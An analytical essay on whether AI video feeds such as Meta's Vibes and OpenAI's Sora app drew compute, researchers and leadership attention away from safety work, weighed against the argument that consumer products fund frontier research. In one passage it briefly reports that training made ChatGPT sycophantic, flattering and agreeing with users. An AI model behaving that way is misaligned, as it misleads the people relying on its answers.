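# Consumer engagement products and the compute, staff and attention of frontier AI developers

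## Engagement products and how a frontier developer divides its resources

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Some of these companies also run engagement products, meaning consumer products whose success the owner measures mainly by how often and how long people use them. Meta and OpenAI each launched one in September 2025, five days apart. Both were AI video feeds, which are scrolling streams of short AI-generated videos that a recommendation system picks for each viewer.

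Critics say engagement apps use chips, researchers and executives' time that could have gone into making AI less dangerous. Others reply that consumer products pay for research, or that a company working on video apps is not rushing to build a stronger and riskier model. Much of the disagreement is about what the company would have done with the same resources if it had not built the app.

### Vibes and Sora

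Meta's Vibes came first, on 25 September 2025. The feed was at the center of the Meta AI app, which people also used to manage Meta's AI glasses and talk to its assistant, according to Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025). Users could make a video from scratch, or take one from the feed and change its music or style, then post it to Vibes, send it to friends or cross-post it to Instagram and Facebook. Vibes accepts only AI-generated video, so users have to animate a still image before posting it, according to Meta's help page. By February 2026 Meta was testing Vibes as a separate app in Brazil and Mexico, which Social Media Today likened to a TikTok where every clip is AI. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New AI Video Feed 'Vibes'*, a Reuters report from the launch, described Meta as betting that its reorganized AI division would bring in new cash from the Meta AI app, advertising tools and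 smart glasses.

OpenAI's Sora app followed on 30 September, along with Sora 2, the video model that powered it. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) introduced it as an invite-only iPhone app for the United States and Canada. Users made clips of up to ten seconds, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI launches Sora app for AI video creation with TikTok-style features*, and remixed other people's. The feature OpenAI promoted most was the "cameo", later renamed "character". After recording a short video and audio sample, a person could appear in any generated scene and choose which other users could include them in theirs. The app was free, within limits that depended on available compute, and OpenAI's only stated plan for revenue was to charge for extra videos if demand exceeded that compute. OpenAI closed the app on 26 April 2026.

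Whether Sora counts as an engagement product is debatable. OpenAI wrote at launch that it was not optimizing for time spent in the feed and had designed the app to maximize creation over consumption. In *Sora 2*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, worried about how addictive such a service could become and promised to change or discontinue it if most users did not feel better off after six months. He also promised in that post that users who truly wanted to "doom scroll and be angry" would get help doing so. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) explains that the ranking system could draw on views, likes, comments and remixes, which are ordinary engagement signals.

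Sora fits the label "engagement product" well enough, since it was a free social app with a personalized feed and depended on people coming back. The label matters less for the question of resources than it seems, and engagement products may even use less compute than creative tools, because the model has to generate a video when someone makes a clip but not when someone watches an existing one. An app that turns viewers into creators will probably use more compute per person than one that lets them scroll.

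### Feeds, chatbots and coding tools

People arguing about "consumer AI" often group together products that place quite different demands on a developer. An AI video feed needs a video model, and its users may pay nothing. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on the company's main language models, and some of its users pay for a subscription. Coding and business tools run on the same language models, but their customers are mostly firms and professionals who pay for work the model does.

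A video feed is technically very different from the other products. In an interview transcript on Versolexis, OpenAI president Greg Brockman called the Sora models "a different branch of the tech tree" from the company's GPT reasoning models. Chat and coding are similar enough that OpenAI has been merging them, with web browsing, into one "superapp", according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. An improvement to the main language model therefore helps both the chatbot and the coding tool, while a video feed shares much less of that work.

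The audiences also differ in size. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks, including coding, over many steps. In June 2026, Brockman estimated that perhaps 10 or 20 million people used them, compared with about a billion for ChatGPT, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*.

A chatbot can acquire some features of an engagement product, for example if its owner starts to reward long conversations. But a flat subscription gives the owner a reason to prefer shorter ones, because each extra message uses compute without bringing in more money. Better coding models speed up work on their own successors, because much of AI research is software engineering. A developer that moves compute from a video feed to a coding tool is therefore not necessarily putting more into safety.

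### How a developer divides its compute

Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity that train and run AI models. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, sorts a developer's compute into three uses. Inference is running a trained model to produce output, and Gan uses the word for serving customers. Capability research makes models more powerful. Safety research makes them less likely to cause serious harm: it includes alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing. If *i*, *x* and *s* are the shares of compute that go to customers, capability research and safety research, then

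*i* + *x* + *s* = 1,

and one share can grow only if another shrinks.

Company accounts seldom follow this scheme. A more common category is R&D compute, which covers experiments, data generation and training runs, including runs for unreleased models. The final runs that produce named models are a small part of it. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that they made up about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The rest is mostly exploration, which a company can probably reduce without delaying a launch. R&D compute also includes both capability and safety work, so a large R&D budget is not evidence of a large safety budget. A video feed uses R&D compute as well as inference compute, because the company has to develop the video model first.

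Different uses of compute compete even though companies keep buying more, because on any given day a developer is mostly dividing up capacity it ordered long before. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that a data center takes a year or two to build or reserve. A developer has to guess its demand that far ahead, and Amodei said that overestimating revenue growth by a single year could bankrupt a company that bought on the most optimistic forecast. Some of the commitments also run for years. Epoch AI, a research group, describes how a long-term lease fixes the amount and timing of Anthropic's payments.

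Amodei illustrated the result with a toy model, though he did not present its numbers as Anthropic's. A company pays $100 billion a year for compute and plans to use half for research and half for inference. The inference half supports $150 billion of revenue, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. If customers instead want $60 billion worth of inference, revenue rises at the same ratio to $180 billion and profit rises to $80 billion, but research drops to $40 billion, or as Amodei put it, "research gets squeezed." If demand is lower than planned, the spare chips go to research and profit falls.

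His account fits paying customers better than it fits a free video feed. A company loses revenue when it turns away a paying customer, but it can cap the number of free videos per day and lose little money directly. OpenAI reserved that option for Sora from the start. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI managers then set compute budgets at quarterly meetings, and that researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between meetings. Demand therefore influences how compute is divided, but executives still decide by how much.

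A developer's total compute can change over a longer period. In Gan's scenario, it doubles every six months regardless of the company's sales. That assumption keeps the model tractable, but it leaves out the possibility that a popular product brings in revenue or investment to pay for more chips. A feed that crowds out research this quarter can therefore enlarge the research budget two years later.

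### What the chips would otherwise have done

In economics, the opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative given up. The counterfactual use of a resource is what would actually have happened to it without the product, whether or not that was the best use. Arguments about engagement products often confuse the two.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and divides them in the shares that Gan assumes for a developer at full speed: 50,000 for capability research, 5,000 for safety research and 45,000 for customers. If 4,000 of the customer chips run a video feed, the amount of safety research the feed displaces depends entirely on what the developer would otherwise have done with those 4,000 chips.

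| Without the feed, the developer would have... | Other customers | Capability research | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| spread the chips in proportion to its other uses | +1,710 | +2,080 | +210 |
| run its coding tool on them | +4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| given them all to safety research | 0 | 0 | +4,000 |
| never leased them | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To a safety researcher, the best alternative use of the feed's 4,000 chips is safety research, where they would raise the budget by 80%. If the developer would instead have allocated them as it usually does, safety research loses only about 210 chips, or 4% of its budget. If it leased the chips only because of the feed, safety research loses nothing. Diversion here means the part of a resource that would otherwise have gone to reducing risk, which can be a small fraction of what the product uses.

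In the proportional case, capability research gains ten chips for every one that safety research gains. A critic who wants the developer to drop the feed for the sake of safety has to say whether that trade is a good one.

### Protective and dangerous capabilities

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of differential technological development gives one way to judge the trade-off. Bostrom assumes that if a technology is feasible and useful, someone will probably build it eventually. Stopping it for good may be unrealistic, but people can still influence the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom recommends slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them, since a vaccine, for example, is worth much more before an epidemic than after it.

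In AI, the protective technology can be a skill that a model has. A risk-reducing capability is one that lowers danger when it arrives early, such as the ability to do alignment research, or to find flaws in software so that defenders can repair them. Work that a company books as capability research may produce a skill that defenders badly need, which makes the two research budgets hard to separate. The same skills also have hostile uses. A model that finds flaws for defenders can find them for attackers, and one that can do alignment research can probably help build a stronger model. The effect on risk therefore depends as much on who gets the skill first, and what they do with it before others have it, as on the skill itself.

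Gan's model supports early protection by treating safety knowledge as a stock, so that what researchers learn now goes on protecting every later AI model. Gan measures the stock by its effect, so that adding ln 2 (about 0.69) halves the monthly chance of catastrophe at a given level and pace of capability. Gan notes that no one has measured how much safety research it takes to add that amount. Even a precise count of diverted chips would therefore leave the effect on risk uncertain, perhaps by a large factor.

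### Researchers and leaders

Compute is the easiest resource to quantify, but a product also takes up researchers' time and the attention of the company's leaders. OpenAI's launch page for Sora 2 credits 26 people with the research and 47 with the product, with one person on both lists. Another 25 are listed under a combined heading for safety, integrity, product policy and user operations. Safety work on a video app includes keeping out harmful clips and protecting people's likenesses. The app can't exist without this work, but it is mostly a different job from aligning a more capable model.

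It is also unclear what the 26 researchers would otherwise have done. OpenAI presented Sora 2 as progress toward simulating the physical world, which it considers critical for training future AI systems. By that description, the team was doing capability research, and its members might well have kept building video models without the app. Some of their skills would carry over to safety research, but a specialist in video generation would still have to learn a field such as interpretability. How much the app took away from work on reducing risk therefore depends on how many of the researchers would have done that work and how much they would have added.

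Leadership attention is even harder to trace, because no company publishes how its leaders divide their time. A developer can hire more engineers and, with enough notice, lease more chips, but it has only one chief executive and a handful of people who can settle a dispute between research and product. Altman personally wrote a launch post for Sora. Brockman later said that pursuing both the video and the language branches was very hard for OpenAI, which suggests that the demands went beyond chips. Neither fact shows that Sora delayed or worsened a safety decision. Showing that would require knowing which decisions were waiting while the company's leaders were busy with the app.

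## The view that engagement products take resources from safety

Critics who think that feeds such as Sora and Vibes starve safety work have mostly made the case in short posts and resignation statements. Put together, their points form an argument with four premises:

1. Compute and senior researchers are scarce, so a developer can't simply buy more of either when it starts a new product.
2. A feed needs both for as long as it runs, and not only until launch.
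3. Without the feed, some of those chips and people would have gone to reducing risk.
4. A successful feed raises its own priority through usage targets, bonuses and investors' expectations.

If the first three premises are true, the developer does less to reduce risk than it would have without the feed. If the fourth is also true, the loss grows, because a popular feed keeps needing more compute, staff and attention.

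### What each premise needs

The easiest premise to accept is that compute and staff are scarce. Data centers take a long time to build, so a developer's supply of chips is limited in the short run. Top researchers also appear to be scarce, judging by their pay. Goldman (2025), in *Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'*, cites reports that Meta offered some of them more than $100 million, typically spread over several years. But this scarcity hurts safety work only if the teams building the feed need the same people as the safety teams. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, would probably not have become an alignment researcher if OpenAI had canceled the app. He says in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* that he did research on video generation as an undergraduate, continued it at Berkeley and worked on Sora from his first day at OpenAI.

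A feed needs compute continuously, since the model has to run for every new clip, but it is less clear that it also needs senior researchers continuously. At launch, OpenAI promised periodic polls of users' wellbeing and larger teams of human moderators, which is steady work but mostly not work for researchers. A feed ties up researchers for years only if the company has to keep improving its video model to hold on to users. Sora may have been in that position. Industry sources told The Verge that it was lagging behind competing video models, according to an excerpt in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*. Meta, however, launched Vibes with the outside companies Midjourney and Black Forest Labs while it continued to develop its own models, according to a launch post by its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Sora and the Big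 Bright Screen Slop Machine* (2025). A developer can therefore start a feed without relying entirely on its own video researchers.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. In the earlier example with 100,000 chips, the feed took about 210 chips from safety research in the proportional case. Premise 3 is true there, but losing 210 chips is far from starvation. A critic who says the feed starves safety research has to show that the developer would have given safety research an unusually large share of the freed chips, or that the feed uses many more chips than in the example.

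Premise 4 is true only if the company measures the feed's success by how much people use it and those measurements influence who gets chips and staff. OpenAI accepted part of this in its launch statement, where it blamed many problems of other apps on business models that reward decisions at odds with users' wellbeing. Investors can apply similar pressure. Analysts told Goldman that Meta's investors mainly wanted products that increase engagement and sell more ads, and saw superintelligent models as a way to get them. But Mike Proulx of the research firm Forrester thought Meta itself was set on building the most powerful models. The part of the premise about bonuses is the most speculative, since there is no public evidence that either company tied anyone's pay to use of Sora or Vibes.

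Sora itself fits premise 4 poorly. It topped Apple's chart of free apps in its first week, but OpenAI closed it less than seven months later, so popularity alone was evidently not enough to keep it open. The premise probably holds only for a feed that also makes money, which describes a company that sells advertising better than it describes OpenAI in 2025.

### What critics said when the apps launched

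Some OpenAI employees publicly expressed unease about the Sora app. Hayden Field's *I've fallen into Sora's slippery slop* (2025), an article for The Verge, quotes John Hallman, who worked on pre-training, the first stage of training a model. Hallman admitted he felt "some concern" when he learned of the release, but thought the team had done its best to design a positive experience. Field also reports that Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, posted about his concerns.

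Other staff voiced concerns less publicly. In a passage quoted in Parekh's *AI: OpenAI & Meta's revolving doors*, The Information, a technology news site, reported that staff were troubled by Sora's shallowness and potential for abuse, and by their leaders' growing openness to advertising. These concerns were about users and the company's direction. Neither they nor Hallman's remarks were about Sora taking chips or colleagues from safety teams, so the staff reaction supports the resource argument less than it might appear to.

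Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, criticized Vibes in similar terms, telling Meta to stop and advising readers to stay away from the app. He expected AI-made videos to be even worse for people than human-made ones once a company tuned its feed for engagement. He liked Sora's video model, but his main objection was to the social network OpenAI had built around it. He also criticized OpenAI for making copyright holders opt out.

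Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, asked in a post that Mowshowitz quotes why a company would spend "staff time and intellectual energy" on Sora if it expected AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) within the current US presidential term. The question is persuasive because a good researcher's time becomes more valuable as AGI gets closer. A leader who expects AGI soon and launches a video app anyway must think either that the app helps the company reach AGI or that staff time is not what limits progress.

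Many other commentators made a cruder version of the point, which Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora* summarized as "a betrayal of the mission". Altman replied to one of them that OpenAI needed capital and was putting almost all its research effort into AGI. His reply addresses the concern that OpenAI has lost interest in AGI, but it does little to address concerns about safety, because nearly all of that research could be on capabilities.

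### What departing staff said

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, made the best-known complaint of this kind when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He had also been disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities. According to The Decoder, Leike thought OpenAI should devote more of its computing bandwidth to preparing for the next generations of AI and making them secure.

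Leike was in a good position to know, since he ran a team that competed for those resources. But he wrote sixteen months before the Sora app launched, when OpenAI had no video feed. His statement therefore supports the idea that products in general can take resources from safety work, but not that an engagement product does so more than a paid chatbot.

Zoë Hitzig came closer to premise 4. She spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models, and left in February 2026, the week it began testing ads in ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) notes that she did not object to ads in themselves. In her New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, she expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's rules. She worried about later ones because the company was "building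 an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She wrote that Facebook had also made promises to its users, which eroded gradually under an advertising model that rewarded engagement. She also cited reports that OpenAI was already optimizing for daily active users. Her essay describes how a product could change a company's priorities, but its subject is ChatGPT, and she did not argue that safety research was losing compute.

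Other people who left in 2026 gave different reasons. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior figures quit OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in the same week as Hitzig's essay. One was Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, which had no video feed that could explain his departure. He warned in a letter that the world was in peril.

At OpenAI, safety staff continued to leave after Sora closed. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July as the company merged safety with research. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, had resigned by early October. *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Robinson objects to the company's trial-and-error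 approach, in which it looks for problems and improves its guardrails in response. He thinks this guarantees periodic failures that grow as systems become more capable. A company could take this approach with or without a consumer feed.

### Three claims of different strength

People who say that engagement products take resources from safety may mean that the products take resources from research in general, that they take them from safety research in particular, or that they change what the company's leaders care about. Each claim needs different evidence, but critics often present evidence for the weakest claim as if it established the others.

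The case that the Sora app took resources from research is fairly good. OpenAI shut it down because it used too much compute, according to *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026), and it had its own research team.

If Sora did displace some research at OpenAI, whether safety research lost anything depends on how the company sets its safety budget. If executives give safety teams a fixed number of chips, a growing feed takes chips from capability research or other customers, and closing the feed gives the safety teams nothing. If safety teams get whatever is left after everyone else has taken their share, even a modest feed could hurt them badly. Sora's total compute use would not show which arrangement OpenAI has.

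Safety research can also lack resources at a company that has no feed. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of very powerful AI, but the team got only 1% to 2%, Tech Brew reported. OpenAI did not yet have a video app at the time. Better evidence that engagement products take resources from safety would be a company refusing a safety team's request while granting one from the feed's team, or raising its safety budget because it had closed the feed.

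The claim about leaders is harder to test, and it could be true even if the feed used almost no compute. People cite hiring as one sign of it. The Information counted about 630 OpenAI employees on LinkedIn who had previously worked at Meta, roughly a fifth of OpenAI's staff. They included Fidji Simo, a former head of Facebook. Simo told employees that she was not interested in repeating her time at Meta, which did not reassure all of them. But some of the former Meta employees may be engineers who never worked on a feed, and the count does not show which arguments win inside the company.

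The timing also weakens the argument that Sora is to blame. According to the report that Parekh quotes, an employee-led task force circulated a survey about OpenAI's culture becoming too much like Meta's at the beginning of 2025, months before the app launched. The feed may have been a result of the leaders' priorities more than a cause of them. Altman's attitude to safety may not have much to do with Sora either. Tech Brew reported that he described himself in a New Yorker interview as out of tune with much of traditional AI safety. To show that a feed changed what leaders care about, a critic would need to identify a decision they made differently because of it, such as cutting short a safety review to meet a usage target.

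### Whether a small team can starve anything

The main objection to this view is that a feed is too small to harm safety work this much. OpenAI credits 72 people with the research and product work on Sora 2, or about 2.4% of the company, based on The Information's figure of roughly 3,000 employees. The project may well have involved a higher share of OpenAI's researchers, but the large majority still worked on something else. A developer that wanted more safety research could also take resources from other work. In the example with 100,000 chips, moving a tenth of the chips used for capabilities work to safety would double the number used for safety without taking any from the feed.

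Critics can reply that headcounts don't measure how much attention senior people give a product. The acknowledgements on the launch page also include Altman, Brockman, Heidecke and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, though someone listed there could have given the project an hour or a month. Altman has said that he made himself get addicted to TikTok to learn about it while OpenAI was developing Sora, and once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday, according to Constantin. Three hours is trivial, but a chief executive who studies a rival's app that closely probably thinks about it at other times too. Small changes in leaders' priorities can also take more chips from safety research than the feed does. If the leaders in the example cut safety research from 5% of the chips to 4%, it would lose 1,000 chips, almost five times what it lost to the feed in the proportional case.

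The other reply is that once a company accepts one product built on attention, it may find it easier to accept the next and to drop the limits it promised for the first. Mowshowitz recalled that Elon Musk once talked about maximizing "unregretted user minutes" on Twitter, and that the word "unregretted" later disappeared. Ryan Lowe, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, welcomed Altman's principles for Sora but warned that market forces keep most social media companies from honoring such promises. Lowe thought OpenAI might keep its promises for a while because Sora was more of a side business.

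Lowe's remark partly supports the objection, since it implies that a small feed puts little pressure on a company. The precedent argument is about what happens if the feed becomes a large business. OpenAI closed Sora before it grew that large. Meta was a large engagement business long before Vibes, so it would be hard to tell whether the new feed had changed its leaders' priorities.

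## The view that consumer products pay for frontier research

People who defend consumer apps start from how much money frontier developers need. OpenAI, for example, expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026. If an app brings in more than it costs to run, the developer can spend the difference on chips and researchers it could not otherwise afford. A critic who counts only the chips an app uses this year would then miss the larger number it pays for later.

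### Altman's reply to Sora's critics

Altman gave the best-known version of this argument on X on 1 October 2025, the day after the Sora app launched. He was replying to a user who had mocked him for wanting $7 trillion to cure cancer and then launching "AI slop videos". *OpenAI staff grapples with the company's social media push* (Zeff, 2025) and Mezha's *Sam Altman explained OpenAI's need for investment* both quote the reply. Altman wrote that OpenAI mostly needed the capital for AI that can do science, and that almost all of its research effort went to AGI. He added that it was also nice to show people new products, make them smile and "hopefully make some money given all that compute need". He recalled that when ChatGPT launched, people had also asked who needed it and where AGI was.

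ChatGPT is the best example in support of this view. Former OpenAI employees told Zeff that the consumer business can, in theory, serve the company's mission, because ChatGPT helps fund research and spreads the technology widely. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, from October 2025, Altman said he had expected ChatGPT to succeed, but on a smaller scale. If a company can't tell in advance which product will make money, it has to try several.

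Altman also told the interviewer that he was by nature more an investor than a manager, and that OpenAI was in some sense betting on a series of startups inside the company, including Sora. A startup investor expects most bets to fail and a few big successes to cover the losses. By that standard, Sora's failure does not prove launching it was a mistake.

The successes would have to be very large. The interviewer cited a Financial Times estimate that OpenAI's recent infrastructure deals were worth about a trillion dollars, and asked who would pay. Altman expected the money to come from OpenAI's revenue, and from borrowing until that revenue arrived.

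A product can also bring in compute without making a profit, if its popularity persuades investors and suppliers to build more data centers. A week after Sora's launch, Brockman said the main lesson so far was that OpenAI would need more compute. *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama*, a Verge article, treats the remark as essentially a pitch for Stargate, the company's data-center project. In a forum thread, *Why is OpenAI releasing products like Sora and Atlas*, one commenter suggests that such products encourage the building of computing power that AI researchers can use when they need it.

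Altman, however, defended Sora as an experiment that OpenAI could afford, and did not promise that a free feed would fund the research. In the same week as Brockman's remark, Altman said that making a profit on Sora was "not in my top 10 concerns", though OpenAI would have to be very profitable someday. He told Stratechery that many people were using Sora to make funny memes for three friends, and that no advertising model could cover the cost of that.

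In *Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine*, Mowshowitz summarized the reply as "Money, Dear Boy", along with competition for talent and visibility. But OpenAI could have sold the video generator without a feed, as he would have preferred, so a defender has to explain what the feed added. Mowshowitz suggested that if Sora had grown into a full social network, it would have been a very valuable source of customer data and revenue, though he didn't think many people wanted one.

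### Learning from release

Another defense of consumer products is that they help developers find a model's failures early. OpenAI has long argued for what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing models in stages and learning from what goes wrong. A company's testers are few and tend to think alike, while millions of users will try things the testers didn't think of. If the model is still fairly weak, the failures users find do limited damage, and the company can correct them before it builds something more dangerous.

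Altman gave Stratechery examples of what OpenAI had learned this way. The company had talked to many rights holders before launching Sora, but they turned out to react very differently to video than to still images, and wanted more control over what their characters did. He said he also learned from the August 2025 launch of GPT-5, a language model, that AI enthusiasts on Twitter and ordinary users do extremely different things with a chatbot.

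A more useful example for safety is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them. Zeff reports that OpenAI has said some of its training techniques unintentionally caused this problem in ChatGPT. Rewarding a model for one thing and getting another is a mild form of the alignment problem, and it is better for a developer to encounter it in a chatbot than in a system that runs a laboratory.

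The example comes from a chatbot, however. The lessons OpenAI learned from Sora's rights holders were mostly about copyright and public opinion, and they will not help much with controlling a more capable model. A feed could in principle have taught OpenAI something closer to alignment. Altman had promised to optimize Sora for users' long-term satisfaction, and Mowshowitz wrote that doing so would mean solving an alignment problem that looked to him completely impossible in practice. He thought OpenAI had no good signal to train on. It could ask users after six months whether the app had improved their lives, but by then the app would have changed so much that the answers would hardly show which decisions had helped.

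Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March 2026. This was about a week before the app was six months old, so the test Altman had set for it never came due.

Learning from release may not require an app for millions of people either. A trial with a few thousand users would probably have provoked the same complaints from rights holders. Robinson's objection that failures grow with a system's capability also applies here.

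### Video models as simulators

OpenAI also justified Sora 2 as a step toward simulating the physical world. To continue a video of a ball flying toward a hoop, a model has to predict where the ball will go. Earlier video models often broke the laws of physics to produce the outcome the user had asked for, and OpenAI presented Sora 2 as much less prone to this. A good enough simulator would let robots and other AI systems practice without the expense and danger of real accidents. Mowshowitz quotes an X user who called video models "essential for RL" (reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards). A commenter in the forum thread claimed more broadly that full AGI requires a strong simulation of the world.

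The same commenter distinguished the reasons for training Sora from the reasons for releasing it, which the commenter listed as making money, increasing doubt in the media and addicting users. Whether or not that list is accurate, the distinction is right, because OpenAI could have trained the model without releasing an app. The app generated data on which clips people liked, but people often like clips with incorrect physics. OpenAI kept its Sora researchers on world simulation and robotics after it dropped the app, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI shuts down Sora app after six months*, so it evidently did not consider the feed essential to that work.

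If the argument succeeds, it also shows that Sora's researchers were working toward AGI, which critics who worry about safety might not find reassuring.

### What the Sora app earned

Estimates of Sora's income come from Appfigures, a company that tracks app stores. Users spent $540,000 in the app in December 2025, its best month, and $367,000 in January, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s Sora app hits a wall after early success*. That brought the total to $1.4 million, including $1.1 million from the United States. By the time OpenAI announced the closure, the total was about $2.1 million. Monthly downloads had fallen from 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million in February.

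At OpenAI's expected rate for 2026, $2.1 million covers about 25 minutes of its cash burn.

Sora probably earned more than this estimate, which covers in-app purchases but not what developers paid to use the video model in their own software. It also excludes any ChatGPT subscriptions that people bought for Sora. Subscribers to the expensive Pro plan could use a better version of the model. But even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, OpenAI would use it up in less than two days.

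A defender could answer that seven months is a short trial and that OpenAI never sold ads in Sora, whereas ChatGPT ran for more than three years before it carried any. But ChatGPT's audience was growing during those years, while Sora's was shrinking quickly. Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator* attributes the closure to OpenAI's realization that the app would never be profitable.

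### What ChatGPT and business customers pay

The financial argument looks much stronger for chatbots. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second. It had more than 100 million paying users, and consumers and businesses each contributed about half of the revenue, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), a Chinese news report. If those users are mostly individuals, they pay an average of at most about $17 a month. The business half is growing faster. By early November, Brockman was attributing most of the revenue to business customers, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

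Advertising is a newer and smaller source of revenue. Altman once called ads in ChatGPT a "last resort" (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). By August 2026, six months after OpenAI introduced them, they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, on 30 November. These annualized figures extend a recent period's revenue over twelve months, so a figure based on one of the busiest shopping days of the year may well fall.

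The table shows OpenAI's annualized income by source. The business and consumer figures come from dividing the total roughly in half, and the consumer figure probably includes income from ads.

| Source of income | Annualized revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI as a whole | about $50 billion | end of November 2026 |
| Business customers | about $25 billion or slightly more | autumn 2026 |
| Consumers | about $25 billion or slightly less | autumn 2026 |
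| ChatGPT advertising | $3 billion | after Cyber Monday 2026 |
| Purchases in the Sora app | $6.5 million | December 2025, its best month |

ChatGPT's ads alone bring in more than 400 times what Sora did at its peak. So Altman was right that a consumer product can earn a lot of money, but his example was a chatbot that people pay for, which is weak evidence of what a free video feed can earn.

Ads blur the distinction somewhat, because an advertising business, unlike a flat subscription, earns more when people stay longer. Ads make up 6% of OpenAI's revenue, so they are not yet the main source of money for its research. But if they keep growing as they did in autumn 2026, OpenAI could come to depend on engagement through ChatGPT, even without running a feed.

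### Who pays for the research now

OpenAI's revenue does not cover its costs. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The company lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 a quarter earlier. The adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). With that pay included, the loss was $13.5 billion.

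ChatGPT may still make money. In Amodei's toy example, a product contributes to research whenever its revenue exceeds the cost of the inference that serves its customers. A company can earn a good margin on its chatbot by this measure and still report a huge loss, because it spends that margin and a great deal of investors' money on research. OpenAI's totals don't show how large ChatGPT's margin is, or whether the cost of serving free users cancels it out.

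For now, investors pay for a large part of OpenAI's research, so a popular app could support that research by helping to raise capital. Excitement about Sora may have helped in the autumn of 2025, but it can't have been what later investors were paying for. OpenAI was worth $500 billion when Sora launched, according to Mezha, and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). By then the app had been closed for more than six months.

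Investors seem to care more about sales. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal expectations. She suggests that slower growth could be one reason the company was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target valuation and the amount it wanted to raise. However, a source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at the 2026 rate of spending.

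### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic runs no feed and sells mainly to businesses, which particularly value its coding tools. Dina reports that it took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI lost more in that quarter than the total of Anthropic's operating losses since its founding, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

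Anthropic counts everything that customers pay for its models through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger by comparison. It should make little difference to the losses, because a company that counts the full sale also counts the partner's share as a cost.

Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, so it also depends on investors, but it persuaded them with revenue from business customers. Its case shows that a company can finance frontier research without an engagement product.

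It is less clear that OpenAI could have done the same. Anthropic was already strong among corporate customers, so OpenAI would have had to win them away, probably by cutting prices. It did cut prices aggressively in 2026. Consumer revenue may therefore be hard to replace with more business sales, which is a good argument for keeping ChatGPT but not for keeping a feed that earned $2 million.

OpenAI's decision to drop Sora is probably the best evidence on this point. The company was putting capital, chips and business products ahead of experimental bets, according to Axios, at a time when every frontier developer was short of processing power. Its executives knew what the app cost and what it might earn, and they concluded that the chips would be worth more elsewhere.

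Meta is the clearest example of engagement revenue paying for frontier research. In 2024 it took in about $165 billion, nearly all from advertising, and made a profit of about $62 billion. Revenue from Facebook and Instagram pays for its models, chips and researchers.

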